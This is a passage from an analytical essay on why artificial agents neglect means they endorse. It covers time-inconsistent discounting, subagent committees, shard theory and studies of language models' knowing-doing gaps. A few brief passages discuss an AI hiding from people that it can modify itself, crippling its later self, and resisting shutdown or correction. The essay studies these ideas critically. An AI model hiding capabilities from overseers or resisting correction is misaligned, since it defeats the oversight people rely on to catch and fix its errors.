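| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | waits | has already collected |

The two-step agent always plans to collect at the next step but then waits again, so it never earns anything. The exponential agent plans from the start to collect at step 3 and does so.

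The two-step agent behaves like the naive Ruth, but it isn't impatient in the usual sense, since it gives the next step as much weight as the current one. Its preferences are inconsistent because its window moves. At step 1 it gives no weight to a reward at step 3, but at step 2 it gives that reward full weight, and rescaling can't turn a weight of zero into a weight of one. If its window had a fixed end at step 10, it would wait until then and collect 0.91.

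Ordinary hyperbolic discounting can have the same result. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, describe a smoker with the discount function 1/(1 + t) for whom quitting becomes 65 percent harder with each period. Quitting one period from now always looks 18 percent easier than quitting today, and easier than quitting at any later time, so the smoker always plans to quit next period and never does.

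Fixed look-ahead is common in engineering. Game-playing programs, for example, often search a set number of moves deep on every turn. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seems to cause serious harm only rarely in games, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example. It may do more harm in other tasks. A program that can always improve its answer slightly by working one more step faces the same pattern of rewards as in their example.

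Foresight would partly solve the two-step agent's problem. If the agent knew how it would choose later, it would collect at step 1 or step 2, much as the sophisticated Ruth does her form today or tomorrow. It would then get 1/2 or 2/3, while a more patient agent could get nearly 1.

### Small inconsistencies

An agent might be only slightly inconsistent, for example because its program rounds numbers. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent loses little. Their bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it depends on how much the agent's weights on future rewards change from each step to the next. The agent's loss, judged by its first weights, can't be much more than the sum of these changes plus the overall change between the first step and the last.

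However, many small changes can add up to a large one, and the paper describes an agent that loses nearly as much as the theorem allows. This agent gives no weight to the current step and equal weight to every later step until the end, so only one weight changes at a time. At any step it can start collecting almost 1 unit per step. But starting one step later yields very slightly more, so it keeps waiting and ends up with about 1 unit in total. In a 100-step task, it loses almost everything it could have collected.

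Ruth's mildest bias also did harm through a small change in weights, repeated every day for a year. An artificial agent may make thousands of decisions a day, so a bias too small to notice in any one of them could still matter.

### Where inconsistent preferences might come from

Time inconsistency doesn't make an agent irrational in the economist's sense, as Miller and Yampolskiy pointed out about the agent that met the trader. The axioms require an agent to be able to compare any two options, and to prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. They don't require its preferences on Monday to match its preferences on Tuesday. Exponential discounting is an extra assumption, and Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, stressed that it was arbitrary. The money pump is a separate argument that gives a time-inconsistent agent a reason to change.

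Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI's preferences might emerge unpredictably from its code and would then almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This argument is weak because neither designers nor training processes pick discount functions at random. Their other suggestion, that an AI might acquire inconsistent preferences from people, is more plausible.

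An AI could become time-inconsistent by serving people who are consistent. Suppose an assistant works for two users and gives them equal weight. Both discount exponentially, one with a δ of 0.9 per week and the other with a δ of 0.5. On average, they value a benefit one week away at 0.7 of its full worth. The assistant would rather get each of them 100 units today than 130 next week, because the 130 is worth 91 today. But if the same choice is ten weeks off, the 100 is worth 17.5 and the 130 is worth 20.4, so the assistant plans to wait for the 130. When the ten weeks have passed, it will prefer to take the 100 immediately.

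*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) describes a government that has the same problem because it discounts at a different rate from its citizens.

The assistant could become consistent by keeping to its first weights, but by week ten the impatient user's interests would count for less than 1 percent of the total. A designer who wants the assistant to treat both users equally every week might reasonably prefer the inconsistency. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes a related point in its title. Non-Markovian rewards depend on the history as well as the current situation, and the consistent assistant must remember how long it has been working.

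### Why an agent might not repair itself

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might leave its inconsistent preferences alone, at least at first:

- It may be unable to change them, perhaps because its creators prevented it.
- It may be unwilling to change them.
- It may be able to control its later self in some other way.
- It may want to hide from people that it can modify itself.
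- The change may take time that it would rather spend on something else.
- Because of relativity, it may lack a fixed measure of the time since the change, which the repair formula needs.

Inability seems the strongest of these. Developers who think they have given a system the right goals have good reason to stop it from altering them, and the same safeguard would stop it from repairing its discounting. But the developers could still repair it themselves. The inconsistency would persist only if they didn't notice it, couldn't find its source or didn't think it worth fixing.

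Unwillingness to be modified is a less convincing explanation for why an agent would stay time inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. She might refuse to have this dislike removed, because she would then no longer mind being neglected by the person she loves. But her two desires conflict at a single moment, whereas time inconsistency is a conflict between an agent's present and later preferences. An agent that repairs its discounting gives up nothing it now wants, since the repair makes its later selves act on the weights it gives outcomes now. It would have a reason to refuse only if it disliked modification as such.

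An agent that can bind its later self has a good reason not to repair its time inconsistency. It might, for example, reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that the later self would defer to the plans of the abler earlier self. Miller and Yampolskiy recognise that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many situations to plan for. Where binding works, the agent does what it planned to do, so its preferences are still inconsistent but no longer cause it to neglect anything.

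As an example of what an agent could lose by making the repair, they describe an AI that would lose resources forever if it spent a few nanoseconds on it, because the universe is expanding out of its reach. An agent wouldn't put off such a short job for long. The effort of the repair is a bigger obstacle for a present-biased agent because, as with Ruth's form, the effort comes now and the benefits come later. A completely naive agent wouldn't see the need for the repair. A partly naive agent might see the need and still put it off forever, as the partly naive Ruth does with her form. But if the repair takes almost no effort, an agent that sees the need will make it at once.

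The other two reasons are minor. Hiding only postpones the repair, and relativity matters mainly to an agent that expects to travel near the speed of light or visit a black hole.

### Discounting in reinforcement learning

How often time inconsistency arises in artificial agents depends on how engineers train them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the standard algorithms discount exponentially. They rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the reward from the next action plus the value of the following situation multiplied by the discount factor δ (usually written γ in reinforcement learning). This equation lets an agent learn from one step at a time.

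The equation fails for hyperbolic discounting because an extra step of delay doesn't always shrink a reward's value by the same factor. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the narrow case in which two independent properties both hold. Discounting depends only on delay, and the discounts for successive periods multiply together. Hyperbolic discounting has only the first property, while weights tied to fixed dates have only the second.

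Some researchers have built agents that discount hyperbolically anyway. Fedus and colleagues used the fact behind Sozou's derivation, that an average of exponential discount functions can be hyperbolic. Their agent learned the value of each action at several exponential rates and combined the results. It beat a strong exponential agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned at several rates and acted on only one did about as well, so the benefit seems to have come from how the agent learned rather than from hyperbolic choices.

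This agent also ignored how much time had passed. Schultheis and colleagues showed that an agent has to take the elapsed time into account to carry out a non-exponential plan made at the start. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that an agent that ignores elapsed time resets its objective at every step. They built a version that keeps the objective it had at the start of the game. With the same hyperbolic discount function, it did better than the resetting agent in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. It also beat an agent that knew the time but still reset its objective, which suggests that the resetting itself lowered the scores. They trained each agent only three times per game, and for a fifth of the usual length.

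Here, inconsistency made agents worse at their task, which gave their makers a reason to remove it. Moghimi and colleagues removed it through precommitment, which makes an agent keep to its initial preferences. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that most reinforcement learning research on non-exponential discounting also uses precommitment.

Cao and Wang study a sophisticated agent, which has to plan around its later choices. Their method starts with a guess about those choices, finds the agent's best response, uses that response as the next guess, and repeats. If the agent discounts steeply enough, the method settles on a plan that no later self would want to depart from. But in one example with weak discounting, it can alternate forever between two plans, even though a stable plan exists. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium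 in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports very limited progress in getting agents to learn such plans in continuous time. It currently seems easier to make an agent keep to its initial preferences than to make it plan around its later choices.

### Consistent but impatient

Coherence wouldn't make an agent patient. Suppose Ruth discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.8 per day. The form's benefits, 2 units a day from tomorrow on, are worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 to her, which is less than the effort of 10, so she leaves the form in the drawer and never regrets it. She isn't neglecting a means she endorses, because she doesn't think the form is worth the effort.

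*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated exponential agents like this one alongside hyperbolic ones. At each of 200 steps, an agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or work toward a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row. None of the exponential agents departed from its plan. Those with a δ of 0.4 or less always took the 4 and earned 792 in total, while those with a δ of 0.6 or more earned 33,000.

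One of the 11 hyperbolic agents also earned 792, for a different reason. At every step it planned to take the 4 once more and then start working toward the 1,000. Lamont and colleagues call it "eternally procrastinating". According to the paper's formula, this agent's discounting wasn't steep enough to explain its behaviour, so the simulation is poor evidence about how steep discounting must be to cause procrastination. But a steeper hyperbolic curve would produce this behaviour. With k = 10, the agent would value starting now at 1,000/51 = 19.6 and taking the 4 first at 4 + 1,000/61 = 20.4.

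The procrastinating agent would welcome a device that forced it to start. The impatient agents would refuse it. They have no reason of their own to change, so any pressure to do so would have to come from their makers or from more patient competitors.

Makers control an agent's patience partly through δ. Researchers treat 1/(1 − δ) as a rough planning horizon, so a δ of 0.9 means about 10 steps and a δ of 0.99 about 100. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) compared horizons on several tasks in a simple grid world. Agents that had to gather 40 scattered items did best with a horizon of 16 or 32 steps. When a large reward would disappear after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. A δ that suits one task may therefore make an agent too short-sighted for another.

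Setting δ close to 1 makes learning slow and unstable, as Moghimi and colleagues explain, so makers may end up with an impatient agent for reasons unrelated to what they want it to achieve. And if every training run ends after 1,000 steps, training never rewards the agent for work whose benefits would come later.

Samiei and colleagues let the agent find its own horizon. It learned values at several exponential discount rates, and how much weight to give each rate in each situation. In all ten runs it got the disappearing reward, though in about half it favoured horizons that weren't the best for the task. But a mixture of exponential discount functions is usually not exponential, as the assistant with two users shows, so this remedy for impatience could bring time inconsistency back. Their agent is partly protected against this because it adjusts the mixture to fit the total undiscounted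 reward.

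## How conflict between parts could persist in an artificial agent

An agent whose discounting never changes can still neglect means it endorses if its parts have different goals. Engineers might build such an agent on purpose, since Dulberg's simulated learners with separate drives did better than undivided ones. Pressure toward coherence should act on such agents too, but a divided agent can be immune to money pumps and still miss opportunities that would further the goals of all its parts.

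### Preferring neither option

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* calls this a preferential gap, and distinguishes it from indifference by what happens when one option is made slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

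Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, and the people choosing can't say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to pick between incomparable answers may pick differently next week, and a system that learns from her choices will then treat her as irrational, when she just couldn't compare the answers.

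### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but would swap either for a pizza with both. Wentworth models it as a committee of two subagents. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any trade that would make it worse off.

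Nobody can money-pump a committee that pays for a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses. Each trade raises the total of its members' scores, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started. Wentworth argues that any agent with finitely many options and no circular preferences behaves like some committee of this kind, though the committee may need many members. His main real example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit. What the market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, so in general no single utility function describes it.

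An agent like this can still do badly. Suppose a software agent has one part that cares about how fast a program runs and another that cares about how reliable it is. The agent could rewrite the program for speed, which would introduce some bugs, and then add checks, which would more than make up for the bugs but slow the program down a little. The parts score the results like this:

| State of the program | Speed part | Reliability part |
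|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 5 | 5 |
| After the rewrite | 9 | 4 |
| After the rewrite and the checks | 7 | 7 |

Both parts prefer the finished program to the current one. But once the rewrite was done, the speed part would veto the checks, because they would lower its score from 9 to 7. The reliability part foresees that this would leave it with a score of 4 instead of its current 5, so it vetoes the rewrite, and the program stays as it is.

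The agent is neglecting a means it endorses. Both parts judge the two steps together to be worth taking, and only the agent's own vetoes prevent it from taking them. Neither part is impatient, misinformed or afraid. A trader couldn't profit from the agent either. If someone offered it the finished program directly, it would accept, and it would never pay to go back.

The committee also can't be maximising a single utility function. It has no preference between the rewritten program and either the current or the finished one, so all three would need to have the same utility. But both parts think the finished program is better than the current one.

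### Agreements between the parts

A binding agreement would solve the problem. If the speed part gives up its veto over the checks before the rewrite begins, both parts can expect their scores to rise from 5 to 7, so the reliability part has no reason to object.

The agreement has to be binding because, after the rewrite, the speed part would gain by breaking it. A promise might be enough if similar projects kept coming up, much as Ainslie's successive selves cooperate for fear of losing later cooperation. The speed part would gain 2 units now by breaking its promise, but it would lose 2 on each later project because the reliability part would veto the rewrite. So it does better to keep the promise if each project has more than an even chance of leading to another.

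Another researcher convinced Wentworth that his committee had overlooked such agreements. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the disagreement as one between two standards of efficiency. An agent meets the weaker standard if nobody can money-pump it, and the stronger one only if it never passes up a guaranteed gain. Wentworth had thought that real systems rarely meet the stronger standard, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent's parts have an incentive to reach it.

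In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. David gives anchovy a score of 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1, while John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. To see how an agreement helps, suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy. On the rest they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni. These are their average scores under three arrangements:

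| Arrangement | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither uses his veto | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John never does, and David gives way one time in three | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject an agreement to drop both vetoes, because he would give way three times as often as John. If he instead gives way one time in three, chosen at random, both benefit. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

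Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomised agreement of this kind can help whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The agreement makes B more frequent and A less frequent without changing how often C occurs. These gains run out only when the agent behaves as if it maximises a single utility function. So on this argument, parts that are free to make agreements will eventually merge into one agent.

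They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a general proof, and list ways it might fail. For example, the parts may disagree about which trades are likely to come up, or bargaining may break down. In the software example, the speed part might insist on adding the checks only with some probability *q*. It would then expect 9 − 2q, and the reliability part 4 + 3q. Both do better than 5 if *q* is above one third, but the speed part wants *q* to be as low as possible and the reliability part wants it to be 1. If both hold out for a better deal, the program stays as it is.

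Merging may also fail to benefit every part. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the part expects and what it favours. A part's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Merging raises each part's probability for an outcome to the power of that part's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. A part benefits if its average score is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

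Suppose two parts both give outcome C a probability of 90 percent. One gives 8 percent to A and 2 percent to B, and the other does the reverse. Merging them with equal weights gives C about 92 percent and A and B about 4 percent each. Each part's average score rises slightly, from −0.375 to −0.360, because the merged agent is more likely to bring about the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, one part can gain only if the other loses. With three or more, all the parts can gain, but for some sets of parts no choice of weights makes all of them better off, so those parts would have no common interest in merging.

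The same model suggests that training could keep a conflict going. If training gives one part more weight while the agent's overall behaviour stays almost the same, parts that pull the other way must also gain weight, unless other parts that pull the same way as the first lose it. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found such parts in any real network, so this is only a possibility.

An agreement might also preserve the parts instead of dissolving them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that even a simple subagent that had secured influence earlier could keep a good deal of it as others became highly intelligent.

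### Gaps without vetoes

Thornley accepts that the committee misses gains but blames the veto rule, not the incomplete preferences. In an exchange below *Why Not Subagents?*, he points out that an agent with incomplete preferences can look ahead and compare whole plans. The software agent wouldn't leave the program alone, because it would see that rewriting it and adding the checks is better. It could do this without ranking the rewritten program against the other two.

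He also proposes a policy to stop traders from leaving such an agent worse off: it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose someone gives up an egg and a dollar for the wedding album, and is then offered the egg alone in exchange for the album. Without the policy she might accept and lose a dollar. With it she refuses, and this doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Keeping to this policy should be easier than keeping a resolution, because it applies only to choices between options that she doesn't rank.

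However, Thornley's approach would only partly solve the software agent's problem. Of the three possible results, only the current program is worse than another the agent could reach. The agent may therefore stop after the rewrite, with scores of 9 and 4, because it doesn't prefer the finished program to that. This would leave the reliability part worse off than if the agent had done nothing. If that part has a veto, it has no reason to accept this way of choosing without a guarantee that the checks will follow. Thornley's approach is therefore better suited to a single agent that can't rank some options than to a group of parts that can block one another.

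Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades they will have a chance to make. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain opportunity as a gamble. Suppose the checks have only a probability *p* of being feasible, and the agent would add them if they were. The rewrite then gives the speed part an average of 9 − 2p and the reliability part 4 + 3p, so both gain on average if *p* is above one third. If the agent doesn't foresee the checks at all, it may miss a gain, but it won't know it has, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

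That answer covers an agent reforming itself, but the agent's makers may see losses that it can't. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process might complete an agent's preferences in advance, which is one of the routes to coherence that Grace describes. Thornley agrees that this could happen but points out that designers may also want to leave some preferences incomplete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He argues that such agents would be useful and would not resist being shut down.

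In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results about agents with gaps in their preferences. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses any currently acceptable plan that wasn't previously worse than another currently acceptable plan. The rule adapts one from Bradley (2015), whose *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. An agent that follows Petersen's rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. So an agent can meet the stronger standard of efficiency without maximising a single utility function.

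Petersen argues that the rule doesn't gradually complete an agent's preferences, even though each choice restricts later ones. In Petersen's example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. Petersen also proves that some gaps always remain in the preferences of agents that can't foresee all their choices. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule completes all the preferences at the start, when the agent picks its plan. Whether the gaps remain matters a great deal if they are meant to make an agent accept shutdown, but it matters less for neglect, because on either view the agent picks a plan that no other available plan beats and carries it out.

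These results show that an agent can keep its gaps without losing anything by it, but they don't show that it will. Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between two options has no obvious reason to protect the gap. If it came to prefer one option, it would start choosing that one, and its present preferences wouldn't count against that choice. He calls this a serious limitation.

### Drives that depend on the situation

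The parts of a trained system may be learned tendencies rather than anything like committee members. *Shard Theory* summarises a 2022 essay in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to work out where it might be. Pope and Turner think human values are collections of such tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations. The same may be true of AI, since people often train it by reinforcement learning.

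*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), by the LessWrong user DragonGod, concludes that powerful AI systems probably won't have a single fixed goal. It argues that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but mammals value play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation. A commenter added that an agent's shards could learn to stop getting in one another's way without merging into one overall goal, since adopting such a goal would require the agent to override some of its present values.

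Shards could produce neglect even without a veto. Suppose training has given an agent one tendency to recommend testing when someone asks about good practice, and another to hand in work when it looks finished. The agent will sincerely recommend testing if asked, but when the work looks finished, nothing prompts it to test. Anna Salamon's account of people who never learned to check their progress is similar. An agreement between the two tendencies wouldn't help, because the one that favours testing isn't active when the work looks finished.

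*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development but argues that training will move past them toward a wrapper-mind, an agent with one goal that directs everything else it does. Training changes an agent whenever it falls short, and tends to make later changes smaller. A collection of tendencies tied to particular situations will keep falling short in new ones. An agent that pursues whatever training rewards, and works out how to get it in each new situation, will need less and less correction. If so, the agent above should eventually learn to test its work because tested work earns more reward.

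This is a good reason to expect the most frequent and serious failures to shrink, but it doesn't show that training must produce a single goal. A reply to *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* points out that an agent can also avoid correction by ceasing to explore or by systematically avoiding rewards. Training also corrects only failures that are detected. If the people or programs scoring the agent's work can't tell whether it tested anything, handing in work early will earn as much reward as before.

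## Whether language models do what they say is best

Researchers can ask a language model which action is best and then see whether the model takes that action. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes it. A model with a large gap resembles Ruth, who can explain what the form would do for her but leaves it in the drawer. Whether the model resembles her in more than behavior depends on why it fails to act, and four recent studies give different explanations.

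### Working out the right button and pressing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly whether models do what they say is best. It uses a bandit task, in which the model chooses among several coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The greedy choice is to keep pressing the button with the best results so far, but an untried button might be better.

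A standard algorithm called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") handles this by giving every button a score and pressing the one with the highest. The score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln(total presses) / presses of this button).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player learns more about a button, and it is infinite for an unpressed button, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

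Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write down this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button that came out on top in its calculations was the one that really had the highest score. These are the results as percentages of all decisions:

| | Pressed the right button | Made the greedy choice instead | Pressed some other button |
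|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Reasoning wrong | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

The paper's headline figure for correct reasoning is 87 percent, although the first row adds up to 90. Both figures are far higher than the 22 percent of the time that the model pressed the right button. Even when its reasoning was correct, it made the greedy choice in 64 percent of cases.

The model can make a greedy error only while some button is untried. Once it has tried them all, the best button it has tried is the best one there is, and the researchers count pressing it as right. So in 58 percent of its decisions, the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

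In the paper's example, the model has pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and the untried buttons infinity. It writes that green has the highest score and presses it. The researchers tried stronger instructions, including a reminder that buttons with infinite scores are always better than the rest, but the results stayed much the same.

The model clearly failed to follow the rule it had been given, but it did not always collect less reward as a result. In this it differs from Ruth, who does not get richer by leaving the form in the drawer. In games with 20 buttons, the larger models lost less reward than UCB, which uses its first 20 presses to try every button once and has only 30 left to benefit from what it learned. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) trained agents to imitate UCB and found that they came to outperform it by sticking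 more closely to buttons that had already given rewards. With 10 buttons, however, the models in the Gemma study did worse than UCB, largely because they stopped exploring too soon.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning, making reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried about 12 percentage points more of the available buttons and lost less reward. When they added a bonus for each new button during training, the share of buttons it tried rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

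The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence is indirect. The researchers trained only the smaller models, but measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model because the smaller ones struggled with the calculations. Training made the small models more willing to explore, but we don't know how much more often it would make a model press the button it had just worked out to be best.

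Imitation worked better. Models trained on 32,000 games played by UCB did about as well as UCB itself, whether or not the examples included reasoning. This supports the argument that an agent's makers can remove a failing once they find it, at least when they know the right behaviour and can generate examples of it.

Schmied and colleagues first reported these findings in April 2025, and the models they used were small and already somewhat old.

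### Noticing a problem and handling it badly

In July 2026, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested more capable models on a harder task. Each of four models ran the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems could arise: a shift in demand, a supplier failure, a jump in freight prices, port congestion, a defective batch or the closure of the Suez Canal. Each week the model read a report containing noisy symptoms of these problems, placed an order and wrote down its reasons. Shipping a unit by sea took three weeks and had a base price of $4, while air freight took one week and cost $15. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

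A number called a seed fixed all the hidden events in advance, so every model faced the same 50 histories. Deb and Krishnan compared the models' total bills with those of two automatic policies. One is a simple rule that tops stock up to a fixed level every week and ignores all the symptoms. The other, the reference policy, reads the same reports as the model, updates the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. The skill score is

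(simple rule's bill − model's bill) / (simple rule's bill − reference policy's bill).

A model scores 0 if it only equals the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference policy. On one seed, for example, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26. A negative score means the model would have done better by ignoring the symptoms.

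| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill score | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, and the two lowest-scoring models noticed them slightly sooner than the others. So noticing doesn't explain the differences in score. DeepSeek's average is somewhat misleading because a few very low-scoring runs pulled it down. Its median was 0.15.

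The models sometimes did too little and sometimes too much. On the seed described above, Claude did too little. In week 16 it recognised that the port was becoming congested and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it still ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. It went four weeks in a row without stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

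At other times they did too much. When the canal closed for two weeks on another seed, DeepSeek noticed at once. It locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although 117 were already in transit and demand was only about 20 a week. It was still paying for these precautions after the canal reopened, and it finished with a score of −1.45. Claude also overpaid on some seeds. It did worse than the simple rule on nine, and on each of those it spent more on air freight than the difference between its total bill and the rule's.

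Because of this second kind of failure, we can't measure the gap by counting shortages. Deb and Krishnan report how often each model ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. The figure ranges from 24 percent for Grok to 34 percent for Claude, so Grok looks best even though it was one of the worst models. Its written reasons suggest that it spent too much on protection, though the researchers did not break down its spending to confirm this. Models also ran out less often in weeks when they had missed the problem, presumably because the worst problems are the easiest to notice. And to prevent a shortage, a model may have needed to order weeks earlier.

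Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. Their comparison is fairer than those in earlier benchmarks, where the reference policy had access to facts hidden from the agent. But, as they disclose, their reference policy still uses the true probabilities, such as how likely a congested port is to stay congested for another week, while the models get only a description in words. If a model spots the congestion but wrongly expects it to clear in a fortnight, the skill score counts the resulting loss as a failure to act, even though the cause is a mistaken belief.

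A model that names a problem is also not committed to any particular remedy. Deb and Krishnan criticise GPT-5.4 because, on 63 percent of the seeds with defective batches, it mentioned the defects but never ordered an inspection. But an inspection costs 40 dollars and, even in the worst state, saves only about 29 dollars on a typical delivery of 20 units. In that state about 6 percent of units are defective and an inspection recovers about 70 percent of those, or 0.84 of a unit per delivery. Each recovered unit saves 15 dollars of repair work and perhaps 20 dollars of unmet demand. Skipping the inspection was therefore usually the right decision, and GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the four models.

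Claude didn't neglect a means it endorsed either. It wrote that ordering more would be a mistake, and it didn't order more. Its diagnosis was right and its plan was bad, but it followed the plan. STOCKTAKE is good evidence that capable models can understand a situation and still handle it worse than a simple rule would, but much weaker evidence that they act against their own judgment.

### Comparing actions with beliefs inside the model

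A model's stated reasons may leave out some of what it knows, so Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs inside the model. They studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world. The model had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. It saw the whole map at each step and moved one square at a time.

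The researchers trained small classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its location, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open from its internal activations. They estimated its preferences by looking for the values of different situations that would best explain its moves. The belief-action gap is how much less value a move has than the best available move, according to these estimated beliefs and preferences.

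Suppose the classifiers imply an 80 percent chance that the model is in square A and a 20 percent chance that it is in square B. Moving up is worth 3 in A and nothing in B, for an average of 2.4, while moving left is worth 1 in either. If the model moves left, the gap is 1.4. If it moves up, the gap is zero even if it turns out to be in B, because moving up was the best choice given what it believed.

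The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing, a fall of 43 percent. The classifiers could identify the model's exact square 35 percent of the time before it reasoned, but only 13 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning brought the model's actions into line with its beliefs without giving it a clearer idea of where it was.

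The weak point is the estimates of what the model wants, which correctly predicted only 29 percent of its immediate moves and 45 percent of its moves after reasoning. Guessing among four directions would get 25 percent. If the estimates are poor, many of the model's moves will look like mistakes. The estimates fitted better after reasoning, so the gap would probably have shrunk somewhat even if the model had become no more consistent. The method also shares a problem with the economists' view that choices reveal wants, because it infers what the model wants from the actions it is supposed to assess.

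Other findings from the study don't depend on those estimates. In three cases the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked about the same map separately. When the model changed its preferred move while reasoning, it was rarely because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. Of 682 such changes, only 14 came with a change in whether its answers about the map were correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, all its answers about the map were correct at the time.

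### Weakness or suggestibility?

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) is the only one of these studies to use the philosophers' term, akrasia. It introduces an "Akrasia Benchmark" of 132 questions with settled answers, such as the capital of France, simple sums and common misconceptions. A model first answers each question in its plain form. If the answer is right, the model has to answer again in three other conditions: with the question reworded, after about 250 tokens of unrelated text, and under "temptation". The temptation can be a claim that many people give a different answer, a wrong answer offered in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

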